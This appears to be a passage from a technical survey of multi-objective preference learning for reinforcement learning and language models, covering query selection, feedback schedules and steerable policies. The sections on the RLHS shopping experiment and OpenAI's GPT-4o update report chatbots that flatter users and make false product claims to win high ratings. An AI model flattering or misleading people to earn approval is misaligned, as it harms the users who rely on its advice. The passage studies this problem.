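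Such rules are still uncommon. Of the 21 interactive evolutionary methods that Quadt and colleagues list, eight choose questions at random, four always ask about the current best solutions, and only three use active learning, which takes account of the model's uncertainty. Quadt and colleagues warn that always asking about the current best solutions can trap the search in a local optimum, a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

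### Learning only the trade-off

MORAL needs few answers because little is left to learn when the questions start. Peschl and colleagues first tested it in a small grid world where an agent had to rescue six people and fight a fire. A hand-written reward covered the fire, and the reward for rescuing people came from 50 demonstrations by another trained agent. A program answered the questions by choosing whichever run saved more people or, if they tied, the one that spent longer fighting the fire.

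After 25 answers, MORAL's agent saved 5.76 people on average and scored 40.1 on firefighting. The 2017 method, which used a single reward model, saved 5.62 people and scored 12.3 after 1,000 answers. MORAL had an advantage in this comparison because the older method had neither the demonstrations nor the hand-written reward and had to learn both objectives from comparisons. MORAL's agent had already learned to save everyone consistently after ten answers, and it used the remaining questions to regain time for firefighting.

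The delivery task included vases that the agent could break. Demonstrators helped people in one set of demonstrations and cleaned the floor in the other, but avoided the vases in both. Peschl and colleagues then simulated a malicious annotator who always preferred the run with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because no combination of the two reward functions rewarded breaking them. This limit protects against bad answers only if every reward function is safe. It also prevents an honest annotator from teaching the system a goal that is missing from all of its reward functions.

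Li and Guo assume that the reward for every objective is known. Their method first trains a set of policies for evenly spaced weight vectors, without asking for preferences. In each later round, a person compares one pair of policies and can call them equal. The method fits a Gaussian process to the answers, a statistical model that predicts utility from a policy's total scores and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then moves the weight vectors towards policies with high predicted utility and trains those policies further.

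A Gaussian process can represent preferences that no weighted sum can, such as a minimum level of harmlessness, but the person cannot easily inspect what it has learned. Quadt and colleagues instead use a decision tree, which divides the space of possible scores into regions and ranks them, so the person can see which objectives are driving the search. On synthetic benchmarks, their method was better than two other methods at finding the most preferred solution, but its final population was slightly worse on average.

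The version of *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 tests its method on a simulated four-legged robot, seven standard robot-control tasks and the design of a system of small power grids. It compares the method with eight others and reports that the four-legged robot ran more naturally and energy-efficiently, in line with human preferences.

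### Learning the objectives as well

A chatbot developer has no known reward for helpfulness, so the reward model has to learn what each objective means from comparisons. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) do this with a method called Pb-MORL. Each query asks which of two short segments of behaviour is better under a given weight vector. For the chatbot, a query might be: "If helpfulness counts for 0.7 and harmlessness for 0.3, is A or C better?" The reward model outputs one number per objective and is trained so that the weighted sums of these numbers predict the answers.

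The weights have to vary between questions. If every question used w = 0.5, a model that scored B at (0.9, 0.3) would fit as well as one that scored it correctly at (0.6, 0.6), since both average 0.6. At w = 0.7, the first model gives B a weighted score of 0.72 and the second gives it 0.60.

A program can compare two segments under a given set of weights by multiplying and adding, but a person would have to imagine holding priorities that may not be their own. The easiest version puts all the weight on one objective and asks, for example, "Which response is more helpful?" Mu and colleagues prove that these single-objective questions are enough to recover the entire Pareto front, including points that no mixed weights can select. The proof assumes a teacher who can compare any two segments under any weights and never contradicts themselves or changes their mind.

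The Pb-MORL tests used a scripted teacher, a program that computes its answers from the true rewards. Pb-MORL performed about as well as a system trained directly on those rewards on three benchmark tasks, and better on an energy storage task and a motorway driving task. The teacher's answers contained no information about the goals beyond the true rewards, so the advantage may have come from the learned rewards being easier to train on.

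*LEMUR* uses questions to learn a separate reward model for each teacher. Each teacher has a profile, a set of weights on the underlying objectives, and the questions use weights drawn at random near that profile. The method trains several policies, each with different weights on the teachers, and each person picks one at the end, so nobody has to decide how much each teacher should count until training is over.

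The tests of *LEMUR* involved landing a spacecraft, running with two simulated robots and closing a drawer with a robot arm. Most used two scripted teachers with conflicting preferences. On the running tasks, one teacher preferred speed and the other preferred slow, energy-efficient movement. Each teacher normally answered 3,900 questions. A single reward model trained on both teachers' answers led to little progress on either goal, while *LEMUR* came closest to the performance of a system trained on the true rewards. On one of the running tasks, 260 questions per teacher were enough to produce adequate policies.

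*LEMUR* also did better than MORAL, but the evaluation gave *LEMUR* an advantage. Each teacher's result was the return from the best policy available to them, and *LEMUR* offered six policies while MORAL offered one, which had to suit both teachers. The comparison with Pb-MORL is fairer because it also had six policies. *LEMUR* clearly beat Pb-MORL on one of the four tasks on hypervolume, which measures how much of the range of possible scores a set of policies covers. On each of the other three tasks, the two methods' scores were within one standard deviation of each other.

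Another method compared in those tests combines the teachers' rewards with a fixed fairness formula, so the trade-off is set before training begins. The method comes from *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique et al., 2026), which used synthetic teachers with deliberate flaws, such as short-sightedness. It earned a reasonably high total reward on the drawer task but never reliably closed the drawer, and it made little progress on the other three tasks.

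Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, object that methods like Pb-MORL and *LEMUR* avoid the conflict by turning every question into a single-objective one. Drago and colleagues instead show the person two behaviours without weights and allow four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable because each is better in some way. In the running example, a person who answered this way would call every pair among A, B and C incomparable. Those answers would show where the objectives conflict but not which response the person wants.

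Drago and colleagues work with a given dataset and do not test a query loop. They prove that with two or more objectives, no model that treats all four answers sensibly has a convex loss, so training can settle on a fit that is not the best one. Their error bound includes a term for this that does not shrink to zero as the dataset grows.

| Method | Given in advance | What the person compares | What the answers teach | Answers |
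|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL (Peschl and colleagues) | Demonstrations, optional main-task reward | Two runs | Weights | 25, simulated |
| Li and Guo | Reward for each objective | Two whole policies | Utility of each combination of scores | One pair per round |
| Pb-MORL (Mu and colleagues) | Number of objectives | Two segments, under stated weights | Reward for each objective | Simulated |
| *LEMUR* | Teachers' profiles | Two segments, under weights near the teacher's own | Reward model for each teacher | 3,900 per teacher, simulated; 200 per teacher in a human trial |
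| Drago and colleagues | Number of objectives | Two runs, with "incomparable" allowed | Reward for each objective | Theory for a fixed dataset |

In the small human trial of *LEMUR*, two of its own researchers acted as the teachers, with written instructions to prefer either fast running or calm, low-effort movement. Each compared 200 pairs of short videos over eight sessions, which took under half an hour in total. The policies trained on each person's answers produced visibly different movement, and *LEMUR* found a policy in between. The trial shows that people can compare the videos quickly, but these teachers knew the method and were following instructions, so they didn't have to work out their own preferences.

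*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that such methods need testing with real human feedback, citing work in which algorithms performed differently with simulated and human teachers. Simulation is an especially weak test of interactive methods because a simulated user with fixed weights cannot show whether people make better choices after seeing what is possible. If people change their minds during a run, a method that treats all their answers as evidence about one fixed w will average their old and new views.

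### Rewards that change while the policy learns

Every update to the weights or reward models changes the objective that the policy is trained to maximise. Many reinforcement learning methods store past experience in a replay buffer and reuse it, which saves a lot of computation. The reward stored with each entry goes out of date as soon as the reward model changes.

A′, the variant of A whose harmlessness the reward model overrated, would enter the buffer with a reward of 0.70. Even if new comparisons then corrected the model and it lowered its score for A′ to 0.55, the policy would keep learning from the old entry that A′ is better than B.

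The usual solution is to rescore the whole buffer after each update to the reward model. *LEMUR* adapts this technique from PEBBLE, an earlier method for a single objective, and stores a separate reward for each teacher. When the weights change, the system only has to add up the stored rewards again using the new weights. When a reward model changes, the system has to run the new model on every stored entry. Pb-MORL also rescores its buffer.

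*LEMUR* tested several of its components separately on one running task. Removing the rescoring made the results modestly worse, and stopping the policies from sharing one buffer hurt them much more. Rescoring may matter more when the early reward model is less accurate than it was in that task.

MORAL has no old rewards to correct, because its training algorithm uses only fresh experience from the current policy. It also keeps the reward functions fixed and changes only their weights. Fixed reward functions learned from demonstrations can become inaccurate, though, as the policy moves away from what the experts did. In *LEMUR*'s tests, MORAL's results on one task peaked midway through training and then steadily declined. The paper attributes the decline to this problem.

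Peschl and colleagues suggest that the 2017 method did badly on firefighting because it kept updating a single reward model, and each update that taught the model to reward saving more people could erase what it had learned about the value of fighting the fire. They also note that a changing reward is hard to combine with a fixed, hand-written one.

### Options the person never sees

In most of these methods, people can judge only what the current policies do. They cannot express a preference for a response that the policies never produce, and the preferences they do express may make that response even less likely.

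Suppose a person's true weight is 0.5, so B is their favourite, but the policy currently produces only A and C. The person finds these equally good and picks A at random. With β = 10 and the same three possible weights as before, the probability of w = 0.7 rises from 0.33 to 0.63 and the average weight rises to 0.62. That is above 4/7, so the policy now trains towards A. If the person had picked C, the average would have fallen to 0.38 and the policy would have trained towards C, so either answer moves the system away from B.

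One more question could correct this. After "A over C", MORAL's rule would score the pair A and B highest, and if the person chose B, the average weight would fall to 0.570, just below 4/7. But the policy has to produce something like B before the person can be asked about it. If it produces only variants of A, the person's answers will reveal almost nothing about the weights.

Peschl and colleagues saw signs of this in the delivery task, where the 2017 method did not learn to avoid the vases in two of three tests, even though the simulated annotator preferred runs that broke fewer. They suspect that such runs were too rare to appear in the questions. They acknowledge that MORAL can also get stuck in a local optimum, because its questions come from the current policy. To reduce the risk, they reward the policy for varying its actions, and they suggest a separate exploring policy for tasks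 where useful behaviour is rare.

Li and Guo respond by delaying the questions. In preliminary experiments, they found that asking from the start was ineffective. They think the early policies misled the person because they were so far from the Pareto front. Their method therefore begins by training policies across the whole range of weights. This loses part of the interactive method's saving, since some of those policies will be ones the person never wanted. Huang and colleagues accept that the first estimate of a person's favourite region may be wrong, and rely on later rounds of questions to refine it.

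*LEMUR* first collects a wide range of behaviour by rewarding the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, and only then asks people for preferences. Without this stage, the policies improved faster at first but ended up worse. All later questions are drawn from this early collection, so they do not narrow as the policies specialise, but they also miss new behaviour that the policies learn later. The reward model can therefore still become inaccurate in the same way as one trained on a fixed dataset, even though people answer questions throughout training.

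## When, how often and at what moment to ask

Researchers who can collect 1,000 answers still have to decide when to collect them. They can ask most of their questions early in training, most of them late, or spread them evenly, and each schedule works with any rule for choosing pairs. Timing also matters for each individual answer. A person can judge a chatbot's advice as soon as they read it, or after they act on it and see the result.

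### Fixed schedules

Interactive methods usually collect feedback in sessions, with training in between. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways of setting the number of queries in each session. In the formulas, t is the number of training steps so far and T is the length of one episode, a complete attempt at the task.

- Uniform: the same number in every session.
- Front-loaded ("decay"): a number roughly proportional to T / (t + T).
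- Back-loaded ("increase"): a number roughly proportional to (T + t) / T.

The table divides 100 queries among four sessions according to these formulas.

| Schedule | t = 0 | t = T | t = 2T | t = 3T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Front-loaded | 48 | 24 | 16 | 12 |
| Back-loaded | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

Collecting feedback early keeps the policy from training for long on a poor estimate of what people want, but feedback collected later covers behaviour closer to that of the finished policy. Christiano and colleagues (2017) front-loaded their queries, asking more of them early in training. In the extreme, front-loading means collecting every comparison before optimisation, and back-loading means asking only when the policies are finished.

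Lee and colleagues used PEBBLE to test uniform, front-loaded and back-loaded query schedules on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks, with ten runs of each. All three schedules used the same total number of queries, but the front-loaded schedule began with twice as many as the uniform one, and the back-loaded schedule began with half as many. Neither alternative produced a large gain on most tasks, and they concluded that both were less effective than the uniform schedule.

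The test probably understates how much the schedule can matter. PEBBLE explores widely before its first question, so even the earliest clips are varied. The teacher in this experiment was a program that never made errors, although other *B-Pref* experiments used teachers that did. It also judged clips by a fixed reward, so its answers could not improve as it saw more examples.

### Schedules that respond to training

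In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) returned to front-loading with R4, which learns from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" instead of comparisons. R4 holds its feedback sessions close together at first and further apart later. The early ratings correct a reward model that starts with random parameters. The longer gaps give the policy time to adapt to each update, so the next clips are more informative.

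The schedule's benefit was small. Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 on three simulated tasks without the schedule, without the rule for choosing clips, and without both. On two of the tasks, R4 did about as well with neither. Either one alone was enough to maintain performance, and the two together gave small but consistent improvements. When rival methods used the same schedule, their results stayed similar or got worse. A program supplied all the ratings in these tests. Kharyal and colleagues also ran a study with eight human participants, but the participants rated a fixed set of clips, so the study could not test the schedule.

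A schedule can also depend on how training is going. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, propose SPARQ, which asks for help only when all of these conditions hold:

1. Some of the question budget is left.
2. A set number of steps has passed since the last question.
3. Performance has fallen by more than a set amount, or has not improved for a set number of steps.

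Muraleedharan and Anamika J H tested SPARQ on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube and could ask for corrective actions rather than comparisons. Without help, the arm succeeded 61% of the time. With SPARQ, it succeeded every time and used 13.2% of the budget, about half of the 26.6% it used when it could ask at every step. But asking at random moments also led to success every time and used only 12.6%. They attribute this to the task being so simple that help was about equally useful at many moments. They argue that SPARQ's steadier rate of questions would be less tiring for people, but they did not measure fatigue.

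The rule also needs a reliable measure of progress, which in the robot task was the distance from the cube. A chatbot developer often has only the reward model's score, which keeps rising during overoptimisation. A developer who waited for the score to stall before asking for more feedback would then ask for none when it was most needed. With two objectives, a rising weighted sum can also hide a steady loss on one of them.

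### Sharing a budget between searching and asking

Money spent on questions is no longer available for finding better solutions. Ungredda and Branke (2023), in *When to Elicit Preferences in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, study problems where it is expensive to find out how well a solution scores, and they make both activities draw on one budget of B units. Evaluating a new solution on every objective costs c_f. Asking the person to compare two solutions that the method has already evaluated costs c_s. When the budget runs out, the method recommends a single solution, x_r, and the researchers measure its quality by the opportunity cost:

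opportunity cost = U(f(x*)) − U(f(x_r))

Here f gives a solution's scores, U is the person's true utility and x* is the possible solution they would like best. Asking too few questions can lead to a good solution of a kind the person does not want, while asking too many can leave the method with only poor solutions to recommend.

The method uses a Gaussian process for each objective to predict the scores of solutions it has not evaluated. It also maintains a probability distribution over weight vectors to represent what the person may want, and at the start every weight vector is equally likely. It models utility with a Tchebychev function, which scores a solution mainly by its worst weighted objective and can therefore select points on the Pareto front that no weighted sum can.

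Averaging over the possible weights gives each solution an expected utility. G* is the highest of these, the utility that the method would expect from its recommendation if it stopped now. The value of information is the expected rise in G* per unit of cost:

value of evaluating x = E[G* after evaluating x − G* now] / c_f

value of asking about y and y′ = E[G* after the answer − G* now] / c_s

To value a question, the method works out the best recommendation after each possible answer, then averages the two results according to how likely each answer is. The whole procedure has four steps:

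1. Evaluate a few solutions spread across the search space and fit the Gaussian processes.
2. Find the new solution with the highest value of evaluation, and the pair with the highest value of asking.
3. Take whichever action has the higher value, update the estimates and deduct the cost.
4. Return to step 2 until the budget is gone, then recommend the solution with the highest expected utility.

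The running example shows how the balance shifts. Suppose the method has evaluated A (0.9, 0.2), B (0.6, 0.6) and C (0.2, 0.9), and that the weight on helpfulness is equally likely to be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. To keep the arithmetic short, let utility be the usual weighted sum. B has the highest expected utility, so G* is 0.60. Now consider asking whether the person prefers A or B:

- They choose A only if the weight is 0.7, which has a probability of one third. The method would then recommend A, with a utility of 0.69.
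- Otherwise they choose B, which leaves 0.3 and 0.5 as possible weights. The best recommendation would then be C, with an expected utility of 0.62.

The average of G* after the answer is about 0.643, so the question raises G* by 0.043 on average. Suppose that asking a question and evaluating a new response each take one unit of resources, and that evaluation would raise G* by 0.03 on average. The method selects the question first. If the answer is B, the best remaining question is whether the person prefers B or C. That question would raise G* by only 0.025 on average, so the method would select evaluation next if its expected gain were still 0.03. If each question took two units, the first question would raise G* by 0.022 per unit, and the method would begin with evaluation.

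Questions are worth less when the Pareto front is narrow. If A and C were (0.62, 0.58) and (0.58, 0.62), the question about A and B would be worth about 0.005, one eighth as much, because even the wrong choice among these responses would be only slightly worse for the person than the best one.

Ungredda and Branke tested the method on synthetic problems with two objectives, comparing four approaches. Each objective had its own ideal point in a square, and moving the two points apart widened the Pareto front. They used three distances between the points and a budget of 30 units, with either action using one unit, and averaged the results over 200 repetitions.

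| Approach | When it asks | How it chooses pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ungredda and Branke's method | When asking has the higher value | Value of information |
| Regular questions, chosen pairs | At fixed intervals | Value of information |
| Regular questions, random pairs | At fixed intervals | At random |
| Two stages | After all evaluations | At random |

About four questions were enough on the narrowest front, and wider fronts needed more. With random pairs, spreading the questions through the run was only slightly better than asking them all at the end. Choosing pairs by their value of information made more difference than spreading out the questions. *B-Pref* reports a similar result on a task with a four-legged robot, where PEBBLE did better when it asked about pairs for which its predictions were uncertain than when it chose pairs at random.

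Ungredda and Branke's method matched or beat the other three even when each of those used its best number of questions, which nobody would know in advance. The one possible exception was on the widest front, where asking regular questions about chosen pairs might have improved further with more questions than the researchers tried.

These results assume that the person never makes an error. Each answer permanently rules out every weight vector that contradicts it. Ungredda and Branke mention that probabilistic models of people's answers are common but leave them out for simplicity. In the worked example, if a person whose true weight is 0.5 chose A over B by mistake, 0.7 would be the only possible weight left. The method would then assign no value to any further question, including a repeat of the first one, and would recommend A.

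The method also looks only one step ahead, so it gives zero value to a question that is useful only in combination with a later one. Ungredda and Branke leave unequal costs, more varied problems and higher dimensions to future work.

### Judging before or after the consequences

The value of advice often depends on what happens when someone follows it. A person who rates advice immediately has to predict the result, and the advice itself influences that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a chatbot trained on such ratings can score well either by giving good advice or by making people too optimistic. The paper uses "foresight" for a judgement that relies on prediction and "hindsight" for one made after seeing the outcome.

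Their main experiment trained chatbots to advise shoppers. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chose among three products or bought nothing. The chatbot could see the products' features but the shopper could not. The true utility of a purchase followed a simple rule:

- Buying nothing scored 0.
- Buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1.
- Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid.

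For example, a shopper who paid $1,800 when a suitable television was available for $1,500 would score 0.83.

A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper. It talked to two versions of the chatbot, made a decision after each conversation and chose the service it preferred. Under immediate feedback, it made this comparison before learning how the purchases had turned out. Under hindsight feedback, the same model also acted as a world model that simulated the outcome of each purchase, and the shopper saw the outcome before choosing. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each advice task. They used them either for DPO or to fit a reward model and then train the chatbot with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

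The table gives the results for a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. In the last row, the small chatbot's own model simulates outcomes.

| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Hindsight, weaker world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

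Liang and colleagues found that shoppers gave almost perfect ratings to chatbots trained on immediate feedback, although the shoppers would have been better off buying nothing. In one case, the chatbot falsely said that two of the products had 8K resolution, while the version trained on hindsight feedback correctly said that none did. With immediate feedback, PPO led to significantly lower utility than DPO. Immediate feedback also led to lower utility for restaurant recommendations and course advice.

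They then tested two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B with 200 people recruited online. Both chatbots were trained with DPO, one on immediate comparisons and the other on hindsight comparisons. Each participant received a requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, made a decision and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Participants gave a second rating, and buyers decided whether to keep the product or return it, which gave the regret rate.

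| Measure | Immediate training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots looked equally good on the first rating, but that rating correlated significantly with true utility only for the chatbot that wasn't trained on immediate feedback.

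A language model, not people, produced all the training comparisons. Liang and colleagues compared human and AI feedback in a separate study but did not train a chatbot on human judgements, so their results do not show that human judges would push a chatbot as far towards false claims. The task was also unusually well suited to feedback given in hindsight, because each purchase had one clear requirement and the outcome followed immediately.

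An inaccurate world model can make the training signal less accurate, but the chatbot cannot exploit the errors by raising people's hopes, as long as the world model predicts outcomes without seeing what the chatbot said. This may be why the small model still produced a positive utility.

Liang and colleagues also calculate how far ahead a judge needs to look. They suppose that rewards lie between a minimum and a maximum, and that each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before. If a judge sees N steps of consequences, the difference in value between two outcomes can be wrong by at most:

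γ^(N+1) × (maximum reward − minimum reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 when N is 0, about 1.1 when N is 20 and about 0.05 when N is 50. Hindsight therefore helps little if the judge sees only the first few steps and the harm occurs much later. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

The moment of judgement can change the trade-off between objectives too. People can often tell at once whether an answer is complete and clear, but its harm may appear only when someone uses it. If a person who weights the objectives equally judges A's harmlessness to be 0.5 when it is actually 0.2, they would prefer A to B, just as the reward model that overrated A′ did. Fresh comparisons can correct a reward model's mistake, but here the mistake is the person's, so collecting more immediate judgements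 would only repeat it.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

A similar problem arose in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

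OpenAI's longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, and that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The company added that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable responses and had probably made the shift towards flattery larger.

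A weighted sum shows how an extra signal can do this even if the original stays the same. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight v and the main signal has weight 1 − v, the candid reply scores higher overall only when v is below 0.375. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish its weights.

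The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of immediate reaction. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its standard evaluations also looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

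This account is weaker evidence about timing than the shopping experiment because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no measurements that isolate the effect of the ratings. It also did not compare immediate ratings with later ones from the same users. The account shows that a developer can add immediate feedback to training, test the result with more immediate feedback and still miss a problem that becomes clear within days of release.

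In its first statement, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The policy may change while developers wait for real outcomes, and Meta's September reward model lost much of its accuracy on new comparisons within a month. Simulated outcomes avoid the wait, but the judgements then depend on how well the simulation predicts real outcomes.

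## Choosing between trade-offs after optimisation

A developer can also leave the choice of trade-off until after training. In the running example, a person would see A (0.9, 0.2), B (0.6, 0.6) and C (0.2, 0.9) before choosing, and two people using the same system could choose differently.

### Many policies or one adjustable policy

The most direct method is to train a separate policy for each weight vector, but the number of policies soon becomes impractical. If weights are set in steps of 0.1, there are 11 weight vectors for two objectives, 66 for three, 286 for four and 1,001 for five.

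Model souping needs only one specialist policy per objective. To get a helpfulness weight of 0.7, the system sets each parameter to 0.7 times its value in the helpful specialist plus 0.3 times its value in the harmless one. It has to repeat this averaging whenever a request comes with new weights, which adds computation each time.

A third method trains a single weight-conditioned policy, which takes the weight vector as part of its input. The weights vary during training, so the policy learns to adjust its behaviour to them. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) proposes this for agents that learn a range of skills, rather than for language models. One number sets the balance between the variety of the skills and their alignment with human preferences, and a user can change it at run time without giving more feedback.

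### How MO-ODPO trains one model for every weighting

Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, trained weight-conditioned language models with a method called MO-ODPO. "Online" means that the model generates new pairs of responses throughout training. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random weight vector, rounded to one decimal place.
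2. Write the weights before the prompt, for example "Helpfulness: 0.7, Harmlessness: 0.3".
3. Generate two responses.
4. Score both responses with a separate reward model for each objective, and add up the scores using the weights.
5. Apply the DPO loss, with the higher-scoring response as y⁺.

If the two responses were A and B, this step would make A more likely when the helpfulness weight is 0.7 and B more likely when it is 0.5. The reward models receive the original prompt without the weights. Nobody compares responses during this training, so human judgements affect the policy only through the reward models.

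Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO on helpfulness and harmlessness in Anthropic's dialogue data, and on the quality and factual accuracy of summaries of Reddit posts. In both cases the two reward models tended to favour different responses. The policies were two small versions of Google's PaLM 2, and the researchers compared MO-ODPO with four other methods:

- Rewarded Soups, which averages specialists trained by reinforcement learning.
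- ODPO Soups, which averages specialists trained by online DPO.
- P-MORL, which also puts the weights in the prompt but uses reinforcement learning.
- Rewards-in-Context, which puts target scores in the prompt and fine-tunes the model on selected responses.

They ran each method at 11 weight vectors and plotted the average reward scores. On both tasks and with both model sizes, MO-ODPO's results Pareto-dominated those of every method except ODPO Soups. ODPO Soups reached the highest score on each individual objective, but its compromises between objectives were worse than MO-ODPO's because each of the single-objective models it combines did badly on the other objective.

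Those scores came from the same reward models that MO-ODPO had trained on, so Gupta and colleagues also had another language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, judge 1,000 responses. MO-ODPO won 3–15% more often than the competing methods, with its lowest win rate against P-MORL. People did not judge the responses in either test.

How the random weights were drawn in the first step affected how well users could steer the model. On the dialogue task, drawing mostly extreme weights produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. In the running example, such a model would offer A and C but not B. On the summarisation task, drawing mostly middling weights made the responses cluster around a single trade-off.

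Even a well-trained model may not follow the weights closely. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the weights guide the outcome but don't guarantee it. With the helpfulness weight set to 0.8, they asked two models how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. MO-ODPO's model advised against it and listed the risks, while P-MORL's explained how to make a fake CV. They present the first response as a good balance, but a person who moved the weight to 0.8 might have expected a more noticeable change.

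### Picking from a finished set

A person can read three responses and choose one, but a larger set requires a search. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) argue that researchers had put much more work into producing such sets than into helping people choose from them. Their tool uses a Gaussian process to estimate the person's utility, shows the option with the highest expected improvement over the best one so far, and updates the estimate after each answer. It shows only achievable options, because impossible ones could create unrealistic expectations.

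They compared several kinds of question. In pairwise questions, the person compares their current favourite with one new option. In ranking, the person places each new option in an ordered list. In clustering, the person picks a favourite and sorts the rest into groups. With simulated users, pairwise questions gave the worst results, especially when the answers were noisy. A full ranking gives the model more information because it relates every option to all the others.

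Fifty people recruited online then used the tool to choose among job offers that differed in salary, days working from home and length of probation. They followed a written description of someone else's preferences and had one minute for each kind of question. On average, they answered about 15 pairwise questions, or 8–10 of the other kinds, and reached offers of similar utility with each kind. They liked ranking most and clustering least, although more of them felt the tool had understood their preferences when it asked pairwise questions. Since the preferences were not their own, the study is better evidence about ease of use than about whether people find what they want.

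Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam used their own preferences to choose among simulated traffic control settings for a busy area. The researchers scored 256 settings on 11 objectives, such as delays and queue lengths for different road users, and removed the dominated ones, which left 75. The experts answered 22 and 20 queries before they were satisfied when comparing pairs, and 8 and 12 when ranking, which both preferred.

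The two experts chose the same setting with ranking but different settings with pairwise questions, so at least one of them chose differently from the same 75 settings when the form of the question changed. This was one small trial, and each expert used the two methods one after the other, so what they learned from the first may have affected their answers in the second.

### How many comparisons are enough

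Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, prove an upper limit on the number of comparisons needed to find a nearly optimal policy for one person. They assume that every policy's scores can be calculated, and that the person has fixed weights and answers "indistinguishable" whenever two policies differ in utility by at most ε.

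The method measures how much better one policy is than another by using lotteries between a policy and no response, which scores zero on every objective. Suppose a person's weight on helpfulness is 0.7, so A is worth 0.69 to them and C is worth 0.41. They first choose A over C. They then choose between C and a lottery that gives A with probability p and no response otherwise.

At p = 0.5 the lottery is worth 0.345, so the person chooses C. At p = 0.75 it is worth 0.518, so they choose the lottery. The method keeps halving the interval, trying p = 0.625, 0.563 and 0.594. If ε is 0.01, the person finds the last lottery indistinguishable from C. C must then be worth about 0.594 times as much as A, which is true only if the weight on helpfulness is about 0.7.

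With k objectives, the method repeats this search for up to k policies whose scores differ in independent ways, then solves linear equations for the weights. It needs a number of comparisons at most proportional to k log(k/ε). The guarantee about the chosen policy is weaker, since even in the better of two versions the loss in utility is at most proportional to k^(13/6) × ε^(1/3). The person's judgement would have to be 1,000 times finer to make this limit ten times smaller. Shao and colleagues leave open whether a better limit is possible.

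People may struggle to compare whole policies, so the method can represent each policy by at most k + 1 examples, each with a probability. For instance, a person might compare a route to the airport that takes 40 minutes 90% of the time and three hours 10% of the time with one that always takes an hour. Weighted by their probabilities, the examples reproduce the policy's average scores exactly. A random sample could miss a rare crash, which might be the only thing a cautious person cares about.

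### Learning a user's weights with AMPLe

Oh, Lee and Ok (2024), in *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*, propose a method called AMPLe, which infers a user's weights from comparisons of responses, so that nobody has to state them as numbers. It needs a reward function for each objective and a policy that can respond to different weights. It then works in rounds:

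1. Start by treating every weight vector as equally likely.
2. Choose the pair of responses for which the two possible answers are closest to equally likely.
3. Ask the user which response they prefer.
4. Multiply the probability of each weight vector by 1 − γ if it agrees with the answer, and by γ if it does not. Then rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1.
5. Take the most likely weight vector as the estimate, choosing at random if there is a tie, and return to step 2.

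The second step is MORAL's rule for choosing questions during training. Each answer makes about half the remaining possibilities less likely. The fourth step is new. γ is a number between 0 and 0.5 that allows for mistakes, so a wrong answer never completely rules out the true weights.

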